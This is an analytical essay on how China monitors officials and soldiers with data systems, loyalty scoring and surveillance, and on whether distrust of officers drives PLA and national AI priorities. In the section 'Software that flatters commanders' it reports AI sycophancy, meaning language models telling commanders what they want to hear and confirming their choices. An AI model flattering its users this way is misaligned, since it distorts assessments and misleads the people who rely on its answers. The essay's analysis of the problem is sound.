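Chongqing scores party committees instead of individual officials. In August 2026 the discipline inspection newspaper described a system that tracks the "political ecology" of 255 committees in districts, government departments, state companies and universities. Inspectors judge a committee's political ecology under six headings, including political leadership, ideological guidance, the use of power and whether the public feels any benefit.

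Twenty-seven agencies, including the audit and personnel departments, regularly send in inspection results, discipline cases, appraisals and information about appointments. They have so far sent more than 57,000 items in over 90 categories. The city has given each indicator a weight, with separate lists for the four kinds of organization. The software turns all this into an index and a "portrait" of each committee's main problems, then issues warnings graded by risk. Inspectors have sent 323 warning notices and pressed committees to correct 3,018 problems.

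In the newspaper's one example, the system flagged a state company for weak party organization and a risk of losing state assets. Inspectors investigated, and the company drew up 106 corrective measures. The newspaper doesn't report whether the measures saved any assets.

The 57,000 items average about 225 per committee, or two or three per category. This makes the system closer to a weighted scorecard than to an AI that learns, and nothing the newspaper describes requires machine learning. An official involved said the system had replaced periodic assessment with round-the-clock sensing, but the agencies still send their data at intervals.

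Pooling the reports could still help by connecting problems that each agency thought too minor to pursue, as matching databases does with graft. But the index contains only what the 27 agencies have noticed and chosen to pass on. A committee with a clean record might be honest and loyal, or good at handling inspectors. The newspaper belongs to the discipline inspection system that runs the index, so its praise is essentially publicity.

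### Attendance, daily logs and scores

Effort ought to be easier to measure than loyalty, because a diligent official usually produces something. Zhen Wang's *How the Chinese Communist Party Manages the Bureaucracy* (2022) describes years of fieldwork among local officials, mostly in Hubei province. Formal evaluations used to matter only for leading cadres, since assessing everyone cost too much. Ordinary staff risked little by doing nothing, and Xi complained of cadres' "unwillingness to perform duties".

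In 2013 one Hubei city began requiring all its employees to record their work every day on a web portal. The portal blocks new entries and changes after a certain date, so nobody can make up a year's worth of records in December. Departments enter their ratings and the portal calculates each person's score, every two months instead of once a year. Employees see only their final score, so colleagues can mark them down without offending them. The city also caps how many people can be rated "excellent", because managers used to give everyone good marks to keep the peace.

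Staff at another bureau clocked in by face scan. They told Wang that they liked it, and one joked that colleagues could no longer sign in for each other. The scanner's sensor data shows whether someone came to work, while the daily log is reported data, written by the person who will be rewarded or punished based on it.

Wang thinks such constant pressure is more likely to produce hard-working civil servants, but concedes that its accuracy is debatable. The fieldwork doesn't compare the quality of public services before and after the portal, but it does show how officials can beat online monitoring. Officials in Hubei had to complete at least 50 hours of online study a year. One busy official let Wang take the courses for him over lunch, and afterward happily reported that he had gained more than two hours of study time.

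### The two-layer panopticon

The best evidence that digital monitoring changes how state employees work comes from Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University. Zhang's *Two-layer Panopticon* (2025), published in *Social Forces*, argues that China has built one layer of surveillance to watch the public and another to watch the people who run the first. The title refers to a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate without the inmates knowing when.

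Cameras and social media monitoring may reveal that a group of unpaid workers is planning a march, but somebody still has to visit, mediate or make threats. The police and grid workers do this. Grid workers are neighborhood staff who each look after a block of households. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts a typical grid at 100 to 300 households and cites an estimate that full staffing would take as many as 1.4 million people.

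Grid workers' duties can be tedious or risky, and their superiors used to have little idea whether anyone was carrying them out. Cities have responded to this principal-agent problem with GPS tracking, body cameras and AI-powered "smart platforms". Grid workers now carry phones that record their movements, and must upload live photographs to show that they are on patrol.

Zhang's team tested the argument with 51,611 government procurement contracts, which show where cities bought technology to monitor citizens or their own staff. They compared these purchases with the occurrence of protests. According to Brown University's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that introduced digital monitoring of grid workers. Monitoring citizens and monitoring staff could each reduce protest, and the two might also reinforce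 each other. Zhang adds that monitoring staff costs less than monitoring a whole population and meets less public objection.

A separate 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, supports the premise that watching the public is not enough. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. A city's density of cameras had no reliable effect on its number of protests. Cameras discouraged protests only within about 200 meters in the most heavily watched places, and may have pushed some protests a few streets away. Facial recognition, which lets the authorities identify organizers and intervene early, was associated with markedly fewer protests.

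The university's summary of Zhang's work calls the shirking problem "solved", which is too strong. The summary gives no figure for how far protests fell. A purchase also doesn't prove that a city used what it bought, and cities don't buy these systems at random. A mayor worried about unrest might track grid workers, hire more police and settle wage disputes in the same year, and any of these could explain the decline.

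Protest is also an indirect measure of effort. Grid workers might prevent it by resolving grievances or by intimidating people who complain, and the data would look the same either way. When they stop protests early, they remove the signal of local failure that David Yang described, so Beijing learns less unless the workers' own reports are honest.

Location data are an especially crude measure of effort. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that sanitation workers in one district of Nanjing had to wear GPS watches. An alarm went off if they seemed to be slacking, and if they still didn't move, a team leader could find them on a screen. A worker who strolled up and down would be less likely to set off the alarm than one who stood scrubbing the same wall.

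### Working for the app

Many local officials came to spend their time meeting the requirements of apps and online systems. The party has long called going through the motions "formalism", and now calls the phone-based kind "fingertip formalism". The China Media Project, a research group, explained in 2024 that officials had to answer endless group chats, enter the same facts in several systems and upload photographs to prove they had finished tasks. A village official said that having fewer group chats to monitor finally left time to meet struggling residents. Users of a compulsory study app about Xi's ideas, or their children, found ways to collect points without studying.

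In *Slim Down Government Apps*, a commentary for the People's Daily website, Lin Feng quotes complaints about checking in to more than 20 government apps a day and earning points even in the toilet. If each app took five minutes, 20 apps would take 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Time spent in an app became a poor sign of diligence once superiors ranked people by it, as Goodhart's law would predict.

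Beijing has been trying to undo this. In August 2024 the party issued rules on reducing the burden on local staff. In January 2026 the State Council added rules for government apps, summarized in Lin Yuchen's *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (2026). The app rules ban compulsory daily sign-ins, rankings by points and tracking of time online, with exceptions for cases such as security and emergencies. County and lower-level governments may not, in principle, develop their own apps.

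A draft national standard, published in June 2026, would make such limits mandatory. Xinhua reported that the draft attributes the problem to an excessive pursuit of data targets and an insistence on leaving "traces" of work. Li Ling and Huang Liling (2026) report in *Government Apps: Repeated Data Collection and Excessive Traces?* that agencies could not demand unnecessary photographs or location tracks, or accept a picture of somebody working instead of assessing the results. The draft would also require AI agents in government apps to record their decisions, the tools they call and the data they read.

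The latest figures suggest progress:

- In 2025, central agencies cut the forms they send down to townships and villages by 57.2 percent, according to Xinhua.
- In Hainan province, the average township went from 96 forms a month to 26, Xinhua reported in August 2026. Software now fills in about 30 percent of the fields that forms have in common.
- By then, central authorities had publicly named ten cases of formalism that year, in three batches.

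Officials who spoke to China Newsweek (2025) also described some relief. One had gone from five or six compulsory apps to one or two. But they said some old problems remained and the campaign had created new formalism. Qinghai province, for instance, now vets official documents for unnecessary burdens with a checklist that has grown from 13 items to 35.

Nearly all the numbers come from the government running the campaign. Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey by the national statistics bureau in which 91.7 percent of staff in party, government and public institutions were satisfied with efforts against formalism where they worked. State employees have an obvious reason to say they are satisfied when the state asks. A count of forms is more reliable, although one long form can take as much time as three short ones.

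The campaign also conflicts with the methods that Zhang studied, because the draft standard would restrict traces such as live photographs and GPS trails. Cities may be able to keep collecting them from grid workers under the security exception. In that case, Beijing would relieve teachers and clerks of constant monitoring but keep it for the grid workers who prevent protests.

Inspectors can also judge officials' work by seeing it in person. In the first half of 2026, officials in Shenyang made unannounced visits to more than 90 local offices and project sites and found 29 early signs of formalism. Cowhig, who translated ten November articles from the discipline inspection newspaper, thinks county inspectors are expanding their work from corruption to government efficiency, including whether public projects work, though ten articles are a small sample. Such visits cost more than an app,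 but it is harder for officials to hide a failed project, such as a tap with no water, than to fake a check-in.

### Why a loyalty score is easy to fake

A test of loyalty works only if disloyal people find it harder to pass than loyal ones. Attending a meeting or praising a speech online is about equally easy for both. Disloyal officials also have more to hide, so they may try harder to score well.

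Suppose that 50 officials in a hypothetical group of 1,000 are disloyal. Of the 950 loyal officials, 10 percent are too busy or bored to keep up their points, so 95 get low scores. Only two of the disloyal officials are careless enough to score low. About 2 percent of the 97 low scorers are therefore disloyal, compared with 5 percent of all officials. A ruler who purged everyone with a low score would remove 95 loyal officials and keep 48 of the 50 disloyal ones.

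Closer surveillance does not necessarily help a ruler measure loyalty. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who differ in how much dissent they want to express and how bold they are about punishment. When the authority sees every infraction, people bold enough to accept the punishment express as much dissent as they want, while everyone else conforms completely, however much they disagree. The model is about citizens, but if it also holds for officials, one who finds the slogans tiresome and one who would support a coup would behave the same way when neither is bold enough to accept the punishment.

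Rulers could look for signs that officials don't know about, such as a sudden change in who telephones whom. These would be harder to fake, but an official who learned the criteria could avoid setting off an alarm. Plotters are also so rare that most alarms would be false.

### Why fear of the score may still deter

A score that measures nothing can still deter disloyal officials who believe it works, because plotters, especially those in the army, need help. Suppose an official believes that each approach to a possible ally carries a 10 percent chance of detection. The official would then put the chance of making ten approaches safely at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and many people would give up at those odds. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of deterrence the "panopticon bluff". It gives rulers a reason to welcome vendors' boasts and flattering newspaper articles about the software,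 even when the claims are false.

Scoring also keeps potential allies from recognizing each other. If everyone attends the meetings and posts the right comments, a discontented official can't tell which colleagues feel the same way.

A bluff about how much the software can detect may stop working over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) studies two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national surveys. It argues that monitoring makes citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. Officials might learn faster than citizens, since some of them operate the systems and know how much the software misses. A ruler could restore the fear by conspicuously punishing a few people, but if the choice of whom to punish looks arbitrary, officials will conclude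 that loyalty doesn't protect them.

Successful deterrence also worsens the dictator's dilemma, because dissent and a warning about a failing bank both involve telling the leadership that it is wrong, and the software cannot easily distinguish them.

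## Does distrust of officers push the Chinese military toward AI?

Disloyalty in the armed forces is the most dangerous kind for a ruler, because officers have the means to overthrow him. Xi Jinping has removed most of the generals who ran China's military. In the same years, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been seeking to buy AI that analyzes a battlefield and suggests what to do. Several scholars think the two are connected, because leaders who don't trust their officers' competence or reports may want to rely on AI instead.

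A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes options to a person who decides. Staff officers do much the same job for a commander, so a leader who thinks those officers are badly trained or untruthful has a reason to want the software even if it is no faster than they are.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best evidence of what the PLA wants is what it has asked companies to supply. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents and translate them, then reviewed a large subset by hand.

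Some requests were for decision support at the highest level. The PLA wanted software that would comb news, social media and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wanted help setting military objectives and allocating resources. Other requests were for battlefield tools that could pick out submarines in sonar recordings, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, or work out a satellite's orbit. One system was supposed to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

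A few requests were for tools to monitor individuals. One was for a system that would score personnel and issue early warnings about them, based on how many dangerous websites they had registered on, including gambling, loan and adult sites. Another was for software to search a phone owner's WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling. A soldier with gambling debts is easy to blackmail, so a military has good reason to look for such signs. But Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA meant to monitor its own staff, other Chinese citizens or foreigners.

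The requests show what the PLA wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so those were probably trials. Classified purchases are missing. CSET chose not to count requests by purpose because many were vague or had several purposes. It is therefore unclear what share involved decision support.

### Where the claim about distrust comes from

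The CSET study's summary states that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The study's conclusions suggest only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making. For this, the study cites an earlier article by Bresnick, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), rather than any of the 9,000 requests. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants decision support but very little evidence of why, since an army is unlikely to tell software vendors that it doubts its own officers.

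The same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, put the claim more strongly in *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, March 2026). They write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that it would be overmatched in a fast-moving war. They warn that the PLA may be tempted to use software as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They don't cite a particular request or a Chinese statement as evidence of this distrust.

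Weakness and inexperience are also different from disloyalty. A nervous young captain may be loyal, and software that helps him plan a route makes up for what he doesn't know. A ruler who fears betrayal needs information that doesn't pass through the captain, or a way to act without him. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that if corruption persists at the top, the PLA's leaders "could seek" AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. According to Nouwens, PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command as a distant prospect and see bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data as serious obstacles.

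### The purges

In 2022, the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA, consisted of Xi as chairman and six officers he had appointed. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives the order in which five of the officers were purged. Li Shangfu was first, in October 2023, followed by Miao Hua in November 2024 and He Weidong, a vice chairman, in October 2025. On January 24, 2026, the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans joint operations.

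That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, on the commission. Zhang was still the only other member when the party promoted him to its Politburo in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reported that a new commission was not expected until the fall of 2027.

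The purges go well beyond the commission. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, built a database of them for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The database lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals as officially purged since 2022 and another 65 as missing or potentially purged, mostly because they were absent from meetings they should have attended. Some of the missing may return, as one theater commander did. Of the 47 officers who held the rank of general in 2022 or reached it later, 41 are in one of these two groups. In February 2026, CSIS could identify permanent holders for only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting officers held another 23.

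The PLA continued routine operations, and its overall activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea rose in 2025, but complex exercises seem to have suffered. In 2024 the PLA twice launched large exercises within four days of a Taiwanese action that angered Beijing. In April 2025, after several of the responsible commanders had disappeared, it took 19 days to respond. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, though Lin and colleagues note that such counts fluctuate naturally.

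The official accusations against Zhang Youxia and Liu were mainly about loyalty. PLA Daily, the CMC's newspaper, wrote that they had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. Some analysts think the two had argued with Xi about how quickly the PLA could modernize. If so, Xi removed two of the people best able to tell him that his army wasn't ready, which would be a damaging example of the loyalty-competence trade-off.

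The purges cannot have started the military's interest in AI. China's national AI plan of 2017 already called for AI to support "command and decision-making", six years before the current wave of purges. The requests that CSET studied also came before most of the vacancies. The authorities officially purged 19 senior officers in 2023 and 2024, but at least 46 more went missing in 2025. These dates don't fit the idea that Xi bought software to replace the generals he had lost. But he may have distrusted his officers long before he removed them, and that distrust could have contributed to both the purges and the purchases.

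### What the army's newspaper says about AI

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the purges and the turn to AI both reflect Xi's problem of controlling an army whose competence he doubts. To study how the army discusses AI, Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control.

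The newspaper published 45 articles in 2018 asserting that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, and 153 in 2025. Their usual reason is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, Xi is imposing the change on a military that has publicly argued against it for years.

The increase is smaller relative to the growth in coverage. The number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing such an assertion rose from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, almost matching the 3.4-fold growth in assertions. PLA Daily seems to have repeated a standard position as it wrote more about the subject, without becoming much more insistent.

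The position is also compatible with heavy reliance on AI. A commander who approves whatever the software recommends still formally makes the final decision. PLA Daily belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, and Lim points out that nothing appears in it without authorization. Its articles are therefore poor evidence that the army's professionals disagree with Xi.

Lim cautions that keyword counts show only how often the newspaper uses certain phrases. Researchers can't use them to tell a serious argument from a ritual sentence near the end of an article, or to learn what officers privately believe.

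Lim's other main finding is that no article in PLA Daily suggests that officers frightened by the purges might send up false reports from which military AI would then learn. The newspaper does cover related problems, though. Some 340 articles connect AI with the quality of its data, and some are technically sophisticated. They describe, for example, a model that directs fire at less important targets because its training data were skewed. PLA Daily also publishes 50 to 70 articles a year about false reporting. But when Lim tried several combinations of search terms to look for this concern, the only results were articles about civilian statistics, enemy tampering or technical flaws in data.

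Nobody in the PLA can publish the problem, probably because it would mean blaming Xi's own campaign, though it may be that nobody there has noticed it. Lim accepts that open sources can't settle which explanation is right, but argues that an army can't work on a problem in its press if it can't name the problem there. Officers may still discuss it in classified papers. The CMC knows that units fake their readiness, since the disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

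There is no direct evidence yet that the purges have made military reporting less honest. The earlier model of lying predicts less honest reporting if the purges made officers more afraid to admit failure but no more likely to be caught lying. PLA Daily used the term "data fabrication" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more fabrication or a campaign against it.

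### Sensor readings and readiness reports

False reports would damage some military AI systems much more than others. Lim separates systems that run mainly on sensor data, such as those for targeting or tracking submarines, from systems that run on reports from the army's own bureaucracy. Software that advises on whether an invasion would succeed, for example, needs data on how many units are ready, what supplies they have and how well they have trained, and much of that data comes from their officers.

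Exaggeration compounds when a plan depends on several units. Suppose an operation needs missiles, ships, aircraft and supply units all to perform, and their officers each report a 90 percent chance that they will. If the four chances are independent, the software calculates the chance of success as

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

If the true figure for each is 70 percent, the real chance is

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

Four moderate exaggerations have made a one-in-four chance look like two in three. If planners could measure two of the four probabilities directly, the estimate would fall to 0.7² × 0.9², or about 0.40, which is still much too high.

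Software could learn to discount the reports if it had true results to compare them with. Wars provide such results, but the PLA has not fought a major one since 1979, according to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025). Exercises could substitute for war, but the CMC's own regulations suggest that units fake those too.

Lim doesn't consider whether AI could expose false readiness reports. Military inspectors could use it to compare fuel receipts, engine hours and ammunition stocks, much as Zhejiang's inspectors match civilian records. For example, a unit that claims a month of hard driving should have used a month's worth of fuel. Such a system would be better at checking how much a unit had trained than how well it would fight. The CSET study describes no request for one, but it largely excluded requests about training, so such a request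 may exist.

Sensor-based systems also need training data, and Bresnick and colleagues note that the PLA lacks much of it, including classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of radars. Systems that read public news and social media don't depend on Chinese officers' honesty either, but an enemy can flood them with false signals.

### Software that flatters commanders

Even with accurate data, an AI system may give a commander the answers he wants. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to be agreed with.

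In June 2026 PLA Daily described AI sycophancy as a "severe threat" to military operations, as Liu Zhen reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A model whose answers fit a commander's prejudices may produce distorted assessments, leave out alternatives and confirm a choice he has already made. The newspaper warned that this would make tactical and strategic miscalculations more likely as the PLA brings generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming.

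Sycophancy in AI models resembles the dictator's dilemma, but fear isn't the cause, since a model's answers are as flattering to a corporal as to a general. That makes the problem easier to fix in some ways. A commander can ask one copy of a model to argue for a plan and another to argue against it, without revealing his preference, and unlike officers, the copies have no careers to protect. But this only helps if the commander and the people who choose which model the army buys want to hear the case against the plan.

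PLA Daily blamed AI models' tendency to agree on how they are trained and the feedback they get from users. This fits Lim's observation that the newspaper readily discusses faults in the technology. A general who survived the purges might also prefer software that agrees with Xi, but the newspaper could hardly print that.

### Commanding from Beijing

Better communications also let a distrustful leader take over decisions that his officers used to make. When messages were slow, a general had to let the officer on the spot decide. A leader in Beijing who can watch a single ship on a screen may be tempted to command it himself, much as superiors who had satellite images gave stricter orders in Junkai Chen's experiment.

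Xi has already centralized command. Lim describes a "Chairman Responsibility System" that routes operational authority through Xi and his personal staff, and suggests this may be why Xi tolerates a nearly empty commission. Decision-support systems could extend the practice. Probasco and colleagues note that these systems can be used to centralize command as well as inform it, and the request to control 80 aircraft from one system shows how far down such control might reach.

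The main limit on micromanagement is time. Suppose 60 units each need a decision from headquarters every hour, and each decision takes three minutes. One commander would need three hours to make each hour's decisions. If software cut each decision to one minute, he could just keep up, but only by approving recommendations almost as fast as he could read them. If an enemy then jammed the connection, all 60 units would be waiting for orders, led by officers with little practice in deciding for themselves.

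The same software could instead let junior officers make more decisions, by giving them advice that only a large headquarters used to have. A request for decision-support software therefore doesn't show whether the PLA wants more central control or less. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralized habits may make it harder for the PLA to benefit from such systems.

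### Inexperience, control or competition?

The PLA could want AI to make up for its officers' inexperience, to give Xi tighter political control over them, or to match the United States. These motives would lead it to buy somewhat different things.

The PLA is developing simulators, wargames and planning aids, all of which an army worried about inexperience would want. FPRI describes AI as the PLA's substitute for the combat experience it lacks. This motive involves some distrust, but only of officers' skill, and it would exist even if they were all honest and loyal.

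A leader seeking political control would buy tools to monitor officers or to work around them. The requests for tools to score personnel and search phones may be examples of such monitoring, if PLA staff are the intended targets. But the idea that decision support serves political control is mostly inferred from the purges, and Nouwens presents it only as a possibility.

There is much stronger evidence that competition with the United States pushes the Chinese military toward AI than that distrust of officers does. The CSET researchers found many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counteract American satellites, and some of the projects closely resemble Pentagon programs. According to Liu (2026), PLA Daily urged faster adoption of AI in April 2026 after its use in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which the newspaper called a "turning point". The United States,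 Israel and Ukraine have all built decision-support systems without first purging their generals, so an army's wish for such systems does not by itself show that its leaders distrust it.

Many American projects for AI-assisted decisions concentrate on planning and managing forces. Bresnick and colleagues report that the PLA also wants software to follow international news, gauge foreign political opinion and predict unrest. This difference might be a sign of distrust, since a leader could use such software to learn about the world without relying on his generals. However, the party's long-standing worry about unrest would also explain some of these requests. On the present evidence, distrust of officers probably strengthens a demand for military AI that would exist without it.

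### How false reports could lead to war

A leader who has removed most of his generals presumably doubts what the rest tell him, and that doubt may keep him out of a war. Software could remove that doubt without making the reports any more accurate, if he trusted an estimate of two-in-three odds more from a computer than from a general. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not help much if the leader had no other source of information.

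He may also have fewer people willing to question the figure. Lim cites the analyst Joel Wuthnow, who expects the danger to be greatest in the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials will take over but have less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about war.

Errors could also make an adversary look more threatening than it is. If Chinese leaders rely on AI to interpret world events, they might mistake a warning from Washington for preparations to attack. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to rethink how it sends such warnings, and they recommend talks with Beijing about the responsible use of decision-support systems. Nouwens adds that foreign governments would struggle to understand how the PLA had reached a decision or what data it had used, which would raise the risk that they escalate too.

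Many Chinese defense experts share the concern. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare and found that many of their writers feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation.

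## Does the wish to monitor officials shape China's AI priorities?

Beijing's support for AI extends far beyond the systems that catch corrupt officials or advise generals, with subsidies for chips, factory robots, language models and police cameras. Most observers explain this without mentioning officials. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, writes that China's path is usually described in terms of "frugal innovation", self-reliance, and state control over how AI develops and spreads.

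### Five possible motives

Beijing could want AI for economic growth, independence from American suppliers, war, control of citizens or control of officials. Faster chips would help with all of these, but each motive would lead to somewhat different plans and purchases.

| Motive | What plans would stress | Where money would go | Main buyers | AI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and industrial upgrading | Adoption in factories, farms and services | Loans and subsidies for companies | Companies | Cheap, reliable models for particular industries |
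| Self-reliance under export controls | Chinese chips and software | Chip makers and data centers | Agencies and firms under pressure to buy Chinese | Models that run efficiently on Chinese chips |
| Military competition | Unmanned weapons, faster command | Defense projects | The PLA | Sensor analysis, drones, planning software |
| Control of citizens | Policing and online content | Local security budgets | Police and internet regulators | Facial recognition, content filters |
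| Control of officials | Auditing, anti-corruption, shared records | Discipline and audit bodies | Discipline inspectors | Record matching, anomaly detection, document reading |

Governments list many uses for technology they would have funded anyway, so a plan can mention monitoring officials even if that was not a reason for the plan. One test is to ask what Beijing would stop funding if every Chinese official were honest and hard-working. It would have little need for Zhejiang's corruption alerts but would still want advanced chips.

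### One sentence in "AI Plus"

China's main program for spreading AI through the economy is "AI Plus". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets its aims in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The government wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

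Three of the policy's 25 numbered items are on governance. They cover city services, disaster warnings, policing, online information and the monitoring of air, water and soil. Only one sentence comes close to discussing the supervision of officials. It calls for faster use of AI in public bidding to improve both services and "supervision". The policy does not mention corruption or discipline inspection.

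A looser count would include environmental monitoring, since automatic air monitors also exposed false reporting by cities. All three governance items together would still make up only 12 percent of the list. But the number of sentences is a poor measure of importance. Six months after the government published AI Plus, the planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines for using AI to look for bid-rigging nationwide.

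The near-silence on officials is also weak evidence because AI Plus is a government policy, while discipline inspection belongs mainly to the party. The motive is explicit in party settings, where Xi has repeatedly told CCDI plenums to build digital and intelligent technology into every part of discipline inspection, as Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan note. Beijing seems to run this effort alongside its main AI program but with different people in charge; the planning agency coordinates AI Plus.

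The follow-up policies also mostly concern the economy and public services. One, which Georgetown's CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and another is about schools.

### What the five-year plan says about AI and about corruption

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 is a fairer test, because it covers party discipline as well as the economy. It gives AI a much larger place than the previous plan did. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the Stanford forum DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 in the new plan.

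In EUCLERA's English translation, the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has 62 chapters, three of which deal mainly with computing, data and AI. The governance uses listed in those three include market supervision, workplace safety, policing and environmental protection. A separate section near the end, on oversight of the party and state, discusses corruption at length. It calls for "traceable" mechanisms to constrain power and for closer cooperation among discipline inspectors, auditors and statisticians. The section does not mention AI, although AI could help with all of this.

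The plan does include one measure that inspectors badly need, the promised increase in sharing of government data across departments, regions and levels of government. Fengjie's inspectors struggled to get such sharing in 2021. The stated aim is to make public services more convenient, which would be reason enough for the measure, though some of the plan's drafters may also have wanted to help inspectors.

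### Following the money

Neither the plan nor AI Plus includes a figure for how much China spends on AI to supervise officials. The known incentives mostly support Chinese hardware and commercial adoption. Charles Sun of Yale told the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry had proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved power costs at some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. Bank loans to small and medium technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, though many of those firms do not make AI.

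American export controls explain much of this. The USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies harder on using domestic hardware than on how they train their models. A government that mainly wanted to catch officials who embezzle would have little reason to care who made the chips, except to keep sensitive files off foreign equipment.

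The plan also offers stronger evidence of the military motive than of the wish to monitor officials. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the plan prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Military secrecy hides how much funding this priority receives.

Distrust of officials does affect AI spending in another way, because officials waste money on AI. They overbuild to impress their superiors, which is another case of the principal-agent problem. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had raced to build data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could power them. By her account of a state think tank's figures, only about 28 percent of Chinese computing use runs on shared cloud services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United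 States. Under the new plan, Beijing takes back more control over where data centers go.

### Policy has followed the economy

The timing of policy changes is another way to compare the motives. A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that China's leaders promote AI for growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. It divides the policy record into four periods.

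From 2017 to early 2020, Beijing invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. It then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, confident in China's lead in facial recognition and in an economy that grew 8.4 percent in 2021. The release of ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind, just as growth dropped to about 3 percent. In April 2023 regulators drafted a rule requiring all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and by July they had softened it. A fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Leaders regained their confidence in AI, which favored stricter regulation, but the economy was still weak, which favored leniency.

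The wish to monitor officials can't explain why policy changed direction in 2020 and again in 2022, because Xi's anti-corruption campaign has continued since 2012, through both loose and strict regulation. That wish could still add steady support for AI. The seven bodies that signed the softened rule included the police ministry and the planning agency, but no anti-corruption body. This is only weak evidence that monitoring officials wasn't a priority, because the rule concerned AI services for the public.

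The Carnegie paper discusses control only of companies, data and what the public reads. It focuses on ministries and regulation, so it might have missed a push from the party's discipline system. It does describe how officials' own ambitions spread AI. Since DeepSeek's success, local governments and state companies have rushed to adopt its models, partly to show competence to their superiors, as they did with other AI systems after 2017. Liaoning province, for instance, set a goal of building a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. The paper calls AI Plus a "policy meme", a slogan that helps people throughout the system raise money for their own projects. A city's purchase of a language model may therefore be better evidence of its mayor's career ambitions than of Beijing's priorities.

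### "AI-tocracy": when police demand shapes an industry

Political demand can nevertheless steer an AI industry. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence. This study of facial recognition, by four economists including David Yang, who also worked on "Autocracy 2.0", examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy AI and whether the purchases then help the companies that sell it.

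They combined three kinds of records:

- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China, taken from news reports between 2014 and 2020
- almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019
- software registrations and exports by 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI

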